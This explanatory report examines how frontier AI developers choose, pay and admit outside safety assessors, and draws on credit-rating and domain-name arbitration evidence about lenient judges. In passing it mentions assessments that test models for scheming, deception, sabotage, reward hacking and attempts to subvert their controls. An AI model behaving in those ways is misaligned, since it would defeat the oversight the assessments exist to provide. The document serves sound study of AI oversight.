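# When the audited party picks the auditor: third-party AI safety assessments and the evidence from other fields

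## Who chooses, pays and admits the assessors of frontier AI?

A third-party AI safety assessment is an examination of an AI developer's models, safeguards or practices by an outside organisation. This section focuses on assessments of "frontier" AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. A handful of companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They keep much of what they know about their models private, partly for commercial reasons and partly because some of it would help attackers. An outside assessor can read material that the public never sees and report on the risks.

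In late 2026, a frontier AI developer usually chooses its own third-party assessor. Other fields have had similar arrangements for decades. The seller of a bond picks and pays the agency that rates it, and a trademark owner who wants to take over an internet domain name picks the organisation that will arbitrate the claim. The worry in all these fields is leniency, meaning a more favourable verdict than the evidence warrants.

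### What an assessor examines

An evaluation tests what a model can do or what it tends to do. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations since the launch of GPT-4, giving testers early checkpoints (saved pre-release copies of a model) and letting them use their own methods. For GPT-5, outside teams tested, among other things, whether the model could work alone on long tasks, help plan laboratory work in biology or chemistry, and carry out cyberattacks. They also looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the research group Apollo Research tested it for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*).

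An audit covers the company as well as the model, and it needs a standard to judge them against. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor would examine how well the company guards its models against theft, how it uses them internally before release, and how it makes decisions about safety, none of which a test of the model can show.

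Full audits in that sense hardly exist yet. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything material, but the technical means to do this don't exist yet. Some work goes beyond testing, though. METR, a nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do and what risks they carry, has reviewed parts of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on a draft of an internal Anthropic review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version lacks.

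A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. One example is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are programs that take actions on a user's behalf. The American accountants' professional body now offers it jointly with the certificate's sponsor, AIUC, alongside a conventional examination of a firm's security controls. The testers return every quarter. A buyer can use a certificate without reading a long report, but learns little about how narrowly the holder passed.

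Companies use words like "evaluator" and "assessor" loosely. Anthropic calls METR an "evaluator", while OpenAI calls it an "embedded assessor", meaning that METR's people work inside the company with continuing access. An assessor's contract affects what it can find out and publish much more than its label does.

### Five powers over an assessment

A developer that invites an assessor in may hold five separate powers over the work.

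The developer may choose the assessor. This selection right can extend to the individual people who will do the work. The developer may also pay the assessor, in fees or in kind, such as free computing power. It may set the scope, meaning the questions the assessor is to answer. A narrow scope can produce a favourable report even if nobody softens a finding, because anything outside it goes unexamined and readers may take the result for a broader endorsement. The developer may also grant or refuse access to models, documents and staff, and may redact or delay the report.

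Until recently, outsiders could seldom tell who chose, paid or admitted the assessors. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically give access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their assessors began to publish more of the terms.

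### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like" access. It was also working with SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several others.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that relays Anthropic's statements, gives the fullest account of METR's terms outside the announcement. Six METR researchers receive Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic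 cannot veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic likened the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its selection, because banks do not choose their examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and can presumably decide not to invite it back.

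Redaction has already limited the evidence published in one assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a much broader right than the one it described in October, perhaps because the study ran under separate terms. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

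That outcome was not typical of METR's earlier work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR found that, apart from cases it marked in the report, no redacted material had been important to its conclusions. The developers could redact material in both studies, and in November Anthropic redacted the core of the evidence. Readers of the November study therefore have to take its conclusions largely on trust in METR, and that is when it matters most how METR came to be the assessor.

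Accenture's position differs in that Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy to embed evaluators, and that the same announcement described pooled or government funding as a better arrangement. Anthropic's criteria for independence are that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to accept one client's fee without depending on it, though the unit doing the work may depend on it more than the firm does. An assessor could meet all of these criteria even if the developer chose it.

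### Four embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ten days later the company published the four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives it time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

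Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published unusually full terms for its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff are to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, judging how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They may read selected evaluations, many transcripts of past runs and, for a handful of models, the raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). They can request more during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

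Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each embedded staff member, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds for a company opening its files to outsiders, but they give OpenAI a say in which individuals take part, as well as which organisation.

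Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it may not publish anything about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redaction to that committee. After this pilot, the two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled its details.

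Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment (the training meant to make them act as their developers intend) or the controls placed on them. They will look at training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, under rules that define what they can access. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

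Many of the researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think none of this amounts to what Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Government institutes

Government bodies also test frontier models, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both began as "AI Safety Institutes". In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed both bodies among the outside testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the version it was about to launch.

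A government institute takes two of the five powers away from the developer. Public money pays its staff, and a developer cannot replace it with a friendlier institute in the same country. But in 2025 OpenAI still provided the access, and an institute has little to test without the model. Government testing also appeared to be working poorly by April 2026, judging by the title of Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published that month.

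| Power | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The state |
| Paying | Fees unclear; Anthropic supplies laptops and offices | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | The taxpayer |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Agreed beforehand: OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Unclear |
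| Access | Anthropic grants it, near the level of its own risk staff | OpenAI grants it, and rules on each further request | The developer (OpenAI in 2025) |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic, in preset categories and without a veto; broader for the November study | OpenAI, for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Unclear |

Accenture takes payment from the developer it assesses, and Transluce does not. It is unclear whether METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Goodfire receive fees from Anthropic or OpenAI for this work. METR is a nonprofit, but nonprofits can charge for their services.

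### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

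The companies agreed on four layers of control. A developer monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside assessor each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems they identify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly.

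Each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the ANI news agency report in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The passages ANI quoted don't define "independent", though the word also describes the assessments and the board committee. The word "partner" lets the developer choose the assessor. "As intended" presumably refers to the developer's own intentions, in which case an assessor could find that weak controls are working as designed.

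Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that assessors need accreditation. That interest is a reason to discount her proposed remedy more than her reading of the accord, which the quoted clauses support. She also warned that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Ten days after her article appeared, OpenAI announced its pilots, which it presents as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but holds that the pilots fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's much wider access.

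### The question about selection

Contracts differ on payment, scope, access and redaction, and assessors have negotiated control over some of these terms. Outside the government institutes, though, the developer still chooses the assessor in every arrangement described here, including the one that involves no fee.

Suppose a developer picks one assessor and a lottery picks another, and both are equally competent, unpaid and given the same files. If their reports would be alike, reformers can leave selection alone and work on fees, access and redaction. If the developer's pick would write a more favourable report, an assessor could refuse payment and negotiate good access without removing the bias that selection creates. So few organisations have assessed frontier AI, and for so short a time, that their record alone reveals little about which is true. Arbitrators and rating agencies have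 much longer records, which may show whether the right to select itself affects verdicts.

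## Why might an assessor go easy on the party that chose it?

The usual argument for outside assessment is that it separates judgments about safety from commercial pressure. A developer wants to release quickly and keep its place in the market, but it must also decide which of its systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call independent auditors a "structural countervailing force" against that pressure. If the developer picks the auditor, some of the pressure can return in several ways, only some of which involve anyone behaving badly: the developer may shop among assessors, assessors may cater to it, strict assessors may go out of business, or an assessor may hold back to keep its access.

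### Shopping among honest assessors

Shopping means choosing the assessor that seems most likely to give a favourable verdict, without any assessor changing its standards. It works because honest assessors disagree. Tests of a complicated system give noisy results, so an assessor sometimes passes a system that should have failed.

Suppose, for example, that a system is unsafe and that each of three assessors would wrongly pass it with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The developer can try all three and publishes only a pass. All three fail the system with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the developer gets a pass with probability 0.488. That is more than double the chance with one assessor, though no assessor has become less accurate.

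Readers could correct for this if they knew about it. Suppose also that half of all systems are unsafe and that each assessor passes a safe one with probability 0.8. After a pass from a single assessor picked at random, the system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If the developer has tried all three assessors, the chance after a published pass is 33%, but a reader who takes the pass at face value will assume it is 20%.

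This result depends heavily on the assumption that assessors' errors are independent. Assessors who run the same tests, or who trained in the same few research groups, tend to miss the same things. If their errors always coincide, the second and third assessors don't improve the developer's chances, and the probability falls back to 0.2. If their errors coincide half the time and are otherwise independent, it is 0.344. Correlated errors make shopping less rewarding, but they are not much of a safeguard because the assessors share a blind spot.

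Compulsory publication is better. If the developer must publish all three verdicts, a reader who goes by the majority will wrongly trust the unsafe system with probability 0.104, and a reader who insists on three passes will do so with probability 0.008. But with the same error rates, the stricter reader would also reject nearly half of all safe systems. The rule must also cover informal requests for an opinion. A bond issuer can ask a rating agency for a preliminary opinion and decide not to hire the agency if it dislikes the answer. *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure* (Ronchetti, 2017) analyses a European rule that makes agencies disclose such requests.

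Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled the problem formally for credit ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises their model as one in which agencies report truthfully, but noisier information gives issuers more room to shop for a favourable rating at the expense of naive investors. The noise comes from the complexity of the asset. When an asset is simple, the agencies' forecasts nearly agree, so issuers gain little by shopping. Frontier AI models are highly complex, and there is no settled test of whether one is safe.

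However, a developer can't secretly try out three assessors if each has to spend weeks inside the company, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI. It can still read their past reports and choose the most lenient one. If the three assessors' false-pass rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an unsafe system has a 0.2 chance of passing when the assessor is picked at random. That rises to 0.3 when the developer picks the most lenient assessor, even if it doesn't hide any verdicts.

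### Catering to keep a client

A judge caters when it lowers its standards to win or keep business. In a second invented example, an assessor has K equal clients, each worth V in future business, and one client's system deserves to fail. An honest failing verdict loses that client with probability q, so it costs qV on average. A false pass comes to light with probability p, and then all K clients leave, so it costs pKV on average. Honesty costs the assessor no more than a false pass when pK is at least q. The size of V doesn't affect this comparison, because a higher V raises both costs in the same proportion.

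With q = 0.5, the chance of exposure must be at least 0.1 to keep an assessor with five clients honest, and at least 0.5 if it has only one client.

The example assumes that the assessor cares only about future income, earns the same fee for the present job whatever its verdict, and would lose its whole business if exposed. A scrupulous assessor would stay honest at a lower p, and one whose clients would readily forgive an exposure would need a higher p. When clients differ in size, the share of income at risk matters more than the number of clients. If one client supplies 60% of the assessor's income, the required p is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, however many small clients make up the rest. Anthropic's condition that an evaluator should not depend on it financially in effect limits that share.

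The example also assumes that only the failed client reacts to an honest failure, which is doubtful in a small industry. If every client hears about the verdict and each leaves with probability q, an honest assessor expects to lose qKV, and the number of clients cancels out too. An assessor with five clients then needs a 0.5 chance of exposure, the same as an assessor with one. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, models this problem. A rating agency wants a public reputation for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among issuers, and in markets with few issuers, wanting to seem lenient can lead it to inflate ratings. Because there are so few frontier developers, the reassuring figure for five clients may not apply to their assessors.

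Bolton and colleagues model catering and shopping together. An agency posts its fee, receives a private and imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer then decides whether to buy and publish it. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an honest bad report earns the agency nothing. If the agency calls a bad investment good and the investment defaults, investors learn that it lied and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever its fee is larger than the chance of being caught multiplied by the future profits it would lose.

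The agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues expect more rating inflation in booms, when trusting investors are common and defaults are rare. They also expect more of it for large or repeat issuers, for the same reason that the 60% client is dangerous in the example above.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, catering would end if the issuer paid a fee upfront, whatever the rating turned out to be. Shopping would continue because the issuer could still withhold a bad report, so they would also make publication compulsory. They add that an agency that has already been paid has little reason to do expensive, careful work. Upfront payment would also not be enough if the client can take its next contract elsewhere. In the example with K clients, no fee depends on the verdict, but catering is still profitable.

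### Why reputation may or may not keep an assessor honest

Rating agencies have long answered such arguments by saying that they need to protect their reputations, because issuers will not pay for ratings that investors ignore. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) defends this answer against the common view that ratings went bad because issuers paid for them. In the paper's model, reputation keeps ratings sound in equilibrium, though some distortion of information always remains.

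Other models give less reassuring results because they make different assumptions about who can check the ratings and where the agency's money comes from. In Elamin's *Believe Only What You See*, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows if nobody can ever verify its ratings. But if investors verify them some of the time, any chance of verification, however small, makes the agency fully honest, provided it is patient enough. Elamin thinks this explains why the agencies did well with ordinary bonds and badly with structured finance (securities assembled from pools of loans such as mortgages).

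*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that concern for reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. It can earn trust by reporting accurately for a while and then collect fees for inflated ratings while the trust lasts. If that is right, a long clean record is weaker evidence about an assessor's next verdict than it looks, at least when the stakes have recently grown.

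The weight a rating agency gives to future profits can also vary with the state of the market. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, note that the value of a good reputation depends on fee income, the chance of default, competition for analysts and expectations about the future, all of which change. In a two-period version of Bolton and colleagues' model, the agency lies in the first period unless future profits carry a weight of at least one divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in four, future profits must count for at least four times as much as present ones for the agency to be honest.

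Lax assessments look harder to detect in AI than in bond rating. Bond defaults are easy to observe, and agencies rate so many bonds that a lax agency will eventually build up a visibly bad record. A model that an assessor wrongly passed may do no visible harm for years. If it does cause harm, outsiders must still work out whether the assessor could have foreseen it, perhaps from a report whose best evidence the developer has redacted. However, several assessors now test the same companies' models, and a rival's later finding could embarrass a lenient assessor. That would raise p even without an accident.

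### Competition for cases

Bolton and colleagues find that adding a second assessor can make assessment worse. In their model, an issuer facing one honest rating agency can only suppress a bad rating, but with two it can also publish a good rating from the other agency, so an honest duopoly serves the market worse than an honest monopoly. Two honest agencies still do better than one that inflates its ratings. The harm comes from the issuer's freedom to choose which ratings to publish. If issuers had to buy and publish ratings from both agencies, they could no longer shop for a good one, and neither agency would gain by inflating.

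Legal scholars have described something similar among judges, who do not live on fees. In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly (2016) use the title phrase for courts' efforts to attract cases. Their verbal theory, supported by five case studies, is that a court's incentives depend on who chooses it. A court that wants cases has to be fair and efficient if both parties to a contract choose it together, but it does better by favouring plaintiffs if the plaintiff alone chooses. The judges' motives may be prestige, interesting work, re-election or money for the local economy.

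Their main case is the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology company but received more than a quarter of all US patent infringement suits in 2014 and almost half in the first part of 2015. Only a few judges need to compete this way, because the cases go to them. *Do German Judges Compete for Litigation by Offering Plaintiff-Friendly Procedures?* (Frankenreiter, Bechtold and Klerman, 2018) treats the district as the most striking American example before the Supreme Court's 2017 *TC Heartland* decision restricted where patent owners could sue.

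The Texas judges favoured plaintiffs through decisions about scheduling, case assignment and whether to move a case elsewhere, which higher courts rarely overturn. They seldom needed to misstate patent law. *Forum Selling Abroad* describes the same habit among German patent and press judges. An AI assessor could similarly be lenient in choosing tests, setting the scope of the questions or wording a summary, while leaving every stated threshold unchanged.

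Defenders of such courts reply that the courts attract cases by being fast, expert and predictable. Klerman and Reilly grant that courts do some of this, but point out that the Texas judges made it hard to get summary judgment, a ruling that disposes of a case without a trial. Summary judgment mostly helps defendants. It is also quick and predictable, so a court competing on speed alone would have granted it freely. They also accept that forum selling is not inevitable. American bankruptcy law gave large companies a wide choice of court for about fifteen years before any court seems to have competed for them.

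A market can become more lenient even if no assessor responds to incentives. Assessors may start with different standards for innocent reasons. If clients prefer the lenient ones, the strict ones lose work and close, and those that remain can truthfully say they never changed their standards. The domain-name provider eResolution, which sided with trademark owners less often than its two main rivals, went out of business after about 18 months. Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes*, takes its decline as evidence that complainants chose providers based on how they tended to rule. Donations could keep a strict AI assessor open without clients, but it would still need developers to give it access.

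### Holding back to keep access

An assessor that takes no money can still have something to lose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) collects earlier work on how researchers who probe a developer's models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats. Some researchers have called for a "safe harbour" that would protect evaluators from both.

An embedded assessor needs access to do its work. Access also attracts staff and gives the assessor influence over the developer's decisions. Losing access to one of five developers could therefore hurt a nonprofit as much as losing a fee would hurt a consultancy, and the calculation for K clients also applies here, with V as the value of access.

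Leniency takes a different form here, because an assessor can go easy on a company without passing an unsafe system. It can leave a question for next year, decline to ask for a sensitive file, or describe a serious weakness as an "area for improvement". Some of this may be sensible, since an assessor that keeps its access for several years may do more good than one that leaves after a single harsh report. But a question that nobody asked is very unlikely to come to light, so p is close to zero and reputation gives little protection. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which will expose refusals but not requests that Transluce decided not to make.

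### Telling the mechanisms apart in data

Pass rates in a market may rise over several years because the products have improved. To test for leniency, a researcher therefore needs a measure of quality that does not come from the assessors, such as later failures or a second inspection. If the assessors still seem too lenient by that measure, the researcher can then examine how each one treats comparable cases.

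Under pure shopping, an assessor treats similar cases the same way for every client. Bias arises because clients take their cases to lenient assessors and unfavourable verdicts go unpublished, and it should be worst where assessors disagree most. Under catering, the same assessor is more lenient with clients who are worth more to it, or becomes more lenient when a competitor arrives. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2020) reports a sign of catering in credit ratings, where agencies are slower to downgrade firms whose borrowing costs would rise as a result, especially their most profitable clients.

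When strict assessors close and lenient ones survive, the average pass rate can rise even though each remaining assessor's pass rate stays the same. For example, five assessors with equal caseloads and pass rates of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% have an average pass rate of 70%. If the two strictest close and the others share their cases equally, the average rises to 80%. Self-censorship may not change pass rates at all, so a researcher would have to look for missing topics and softened wording, perhaps by comparing an assessor's reports on models it needs permission to test with its reports on models that anyone can download.

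Leniency can also arise when no one chose the judge. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, show that a trading platform has an incentive to inflate its sellers' ratings because it earns a commission on sales. Evidence that a paid judge is lenient is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the right to choose the judge causes leniency.

The hardest problem is that clients who pick different judges may already differ from each other. Delaware's bankruptcy court drew most large American bankruptcies in the early 1990s, and the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that it did so by approving whatever the companies' managers proposed. His figures for 1991 to 1996, as reported by Klerman and Reilly, show that 54% of firms that reorganised in Delaware failed again within five years, against 31% in New York and 14% elsewhere. Kenneth Ayotte and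 David Skeel replied that firms more likely to fail would choose a cheaper and faster court, so the gap could exist even if Delaware's judges did nothing wrong. Robert Rasmussen excluded cases in which the parties had negotiated the plan before filing, and found no statistically significant difference between Delaware and other busy courts. LoPucki's best answer is that failure rates in other courts rose to roughly Delaware's level when those courts copied its practices. That favours his explanation, though the firms filing in those courts may have changed as well.

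## Did trademark owners pick the domain-name arbitrators most likely to side with them?

Disputes over internet domain names provide evidence on what happens when one side picks the arbitrator. Since December 1999, trademark owners have used the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), a system of private arbitration, to take domain names from people they think are abusing their marks.

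The trademark owner who picks a UDRP arbitrator is the accuser, whereas the AI developer who picks a safety assessor is the party being examined. Favouring the chooser would therefore make an arbitrator harsh on the person whose conduct is in question, but would make an assessor lenient. In both arrangements, one interested side picks the judge and the people on the other side have no say.

### How a case works

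ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages the domain-name system, adopted the policy in October 1999. Anyone who registers a .com, .net or .org name accepts the policy as part of the registration contract, and it now also covers many newer domain endings. ICANN leaves disputes to "providers" it approves, which administer the cases and keep lists of panelists, mostly lawyers and former judges. Three providers handled nearly all the early cases: the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva; the National Arbitration Forum (NAF) in Minneapolis, now called FORUM; and eResolution, a company in Montreal.

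The trademark owner, or complainant, has to prove all three elements of the policy, which CIIDRC's *Course Materials* (2022) reproduce. The domain name must be identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights. The registrant must have no rights or legitimate interests in the name. And the registrant must have registered the name in bad faith and be using it in bad faith. The policy gives examples of bad faith, such as registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner, but the list is open-ended and gives panelists considerable discretion.

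Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (2026), describe how a dispute proceeds. The complainant chooses a provider and files there. The provider asks the registrar (the company that sold the name) to lock the name and notifies the registrant, who has 20 days to respond. The provider appoints one panelist, or three if either side has asked for them, and the panel has 14 days to decide. A successful complainant gets the name or has it cancelled, but cannot recover money. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision, so that the losing registrant can go to court.

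The complainant pays, but a registrant who asks for three panelists must share the cost. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that a complainant without a lawyer spends about $1,720 per dispute at current prices, while legal fees of around $100,000 are common in American court cases about domain names. The provider collects its fee whoever wins, so its only financial motive to please the complainant is the hope of future cases.

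If the registrant does not respond, the panelist must still decide whether the complainant has proved all three points, but in practice the complainant nearly always wins. In *Rough Justice* (2000), Mueller found that registrants defaulted in 34% of the first 478 cases and that complainants won 98% of those defaults. He thought many registrants had abandoned names they saw little point in defending, though some may not have received notice in time.

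ICANN designed the policy for flagrant "cybersquatting", in which someone registers another company's brand as a domain name to profit from it. Complainants may therefore deserve to win 80% or 90% of cases, so a win rate that high is not evidence of bias. Researchers have instead looked at differences between providers and whether complainants' choices follow them.

### Mueller's first 621 decisions

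Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, analysed 621 cases that panels decided between December 1999 and June 2000. He also counted filings up to the end of October 2000.

| Provider | Share of filings to October 2000 | Complainant lost | Average days to a decision | Fee for one name during the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 61% | 18% | 45 | $1,000 |
| NAF | 31% | 19% | 37 | $750 |
| eResolution | 7% | 49% | 55 | $750 |

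Complainants lost nearly half their cases at eResolution and fewer than a fifth at the other two, and eResolution had by far the smallest share. Mueller concluded that forum shopping existed "to some degree". (Lawyers use this term for shopping among courts or arbitrators.)

He backed this up with a regression that controlled for the complainant's country and the time each case took. The odds that a case had gone to eResolution rather than WIPO were about four times as high when the complainant lost as when the complainant won (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 7.8). There was no clear difference between NAF and WIPO.

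This regression is weak evidence of forum shopping because it relates the choice of provider to the outcome of the same case, which the complainant could not have known when filing. It confirms that eResolution's panelists ruled differently or heard different cases, but not that complainants noticed the difference.

Mueller's monthly figures are another reason to doubt that avoidance explains eResolution's small share. That share was only about 10% in the first three months, before complainants could have learned that eResolution was strict. It then moved between 4% and 9% until October. Avoidance can therefore explain only the later decline. The larger shift in 2000 was from NAF to WIPO, with NAF's share falling from 43% to 27%, and complainants did about equally well at both.

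Even a well-informed complainant could only choose a provider by its average results, because the provider appoints the panelist in an ordinary case. For example, an angry customer of a car dealer named Quirk registered eight domain names containing the dealer's name and pointed them at a site that criticised it. The dealer filed three complaints with NAF. Two panelists ordered transfers, and the third held that the customer was exercising a right to free speech.

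### Did defaults explain eResolution's low win rate?

In *Fair.com?* (2001), Geist extended the comparison to all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001 and found that 90% of complainants chose the two providers with the most favourable records. Because there were only three providers of any size, this is nearly the same fact as eResolution's small share and adds little evidence.

M. Scott Donahey replied that Geist had ignored defaults, the cases in which the registrant never answered. A commentary hosted by York University quotes him as arguing that the difference in outcomes depended on "whether the cases were default cases or contested cases". If WIPO and NAF had more defaults, their complainants could have won more often even with panelists no more generous than eResolution's.

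Mueller had too few cases to settle this. In the contested cases that reached a decision, complainants won 71% at WIPO, 66% at NAF and 52% at eResolution. But the eResolution figure comes from only 23 cases, so chance alone could easily produce the gap between it and the other two.

Geist replied in *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse* (2002) with data from 4,332 decisions. Registrants defaulted in 54% of them. When they defaulted, complainants won 98% of the time at NAF, 92% at WIPO and 79% at eResolution. In contested cases, complainants won 69% of the time at NAF, 70% at WIPO and 50% at eResolution. If each provider had had the same 54% default rate, complainants would have won about 85% of cases at NAF, 82% at WIPO and 66% at eResolution. Because eResolution's rate would still have been 16 to 19 points lower than the others, Donahey's explanation does not account for the difference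 between providers, though defaults help explain why complainants win so often at all three.

The cases may still have differed in ways that defaults do not capture. eResolution was cheap, so it may have attracted people with weak claims and no lawyer, which would make its panelists look stricter than they were. Alternatively, lawyers may have known that eResolution was strict and taken only their strongest claims there. That would have raised complainants' win rate at eResolution and made the observed difference between providers smaller than the true difference in their standards. Nobody gave the same cases to panelists at all three providers, so the evidence does not rule out either possibility.

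The International Trademark Association (INTA), which represents trademark owners, objected more generally that complainants win because they bring clear cases with strong evidence, and that Mueller and Geist wrongly treated a 50% win rate as normal. Kesan and Gallo (2005), in *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, point out that both men had expected complainants to win more often than registrants. Comparing the providers requires only that their cases be similar, whatever the "normal" rate is, and INTA's argument about strong evidence would apply to all three.

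eResolution closed in late 2001. (Kesan and Gallo date the closure to November, and Geist to December.) Geist called it forum shopping's first victim among the providers, because it "could not compete with rivals that tended to favour complainants". INTA answered that the bankruptcy might have had several causes unrelated to shopping. A company with 7% of a market of about 300 cases a month, charging $750 for most of them, would have taken in around $16,000 a month before paying its panelists. It might have struggled even if its panelists had ruled exactly as WIPO's did.

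### Speed, price and geography

If complainants were not shopping for favourable verdicts, they may have had other reasons to prefer WIPO and NAF, though price is an unlikely one. eResolution was at least as cheap as its rivals, and WIPO, which had most of the cases, charged more than NAF or eResolution for a dispute about one name. WIPO raised its basic fee from $1,000 to $1,500 in August 2000, and its share of cases was 66% that month, 63% in September and 66% in October. Complainants may not have thought much about the fee because it is small next to a lawyer's bill or the value of a good domain name.

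In Mueller's regression, the complainant's country was the best predictor of whether a case went to WIPO or NAF. In his sample, 77% of complainants from outside the United States went to WIPO, while 92% of NAF's complainants were American. WIPO was the first provider to open and the best known internationally. Mueller argued that this pattern was compatible with forum shopping, because complainants who expect the same result from two providers can choose between them on other grounds. That is reasonable, but it means that the choice between the two largest providers isn't evidence of forum shopping.

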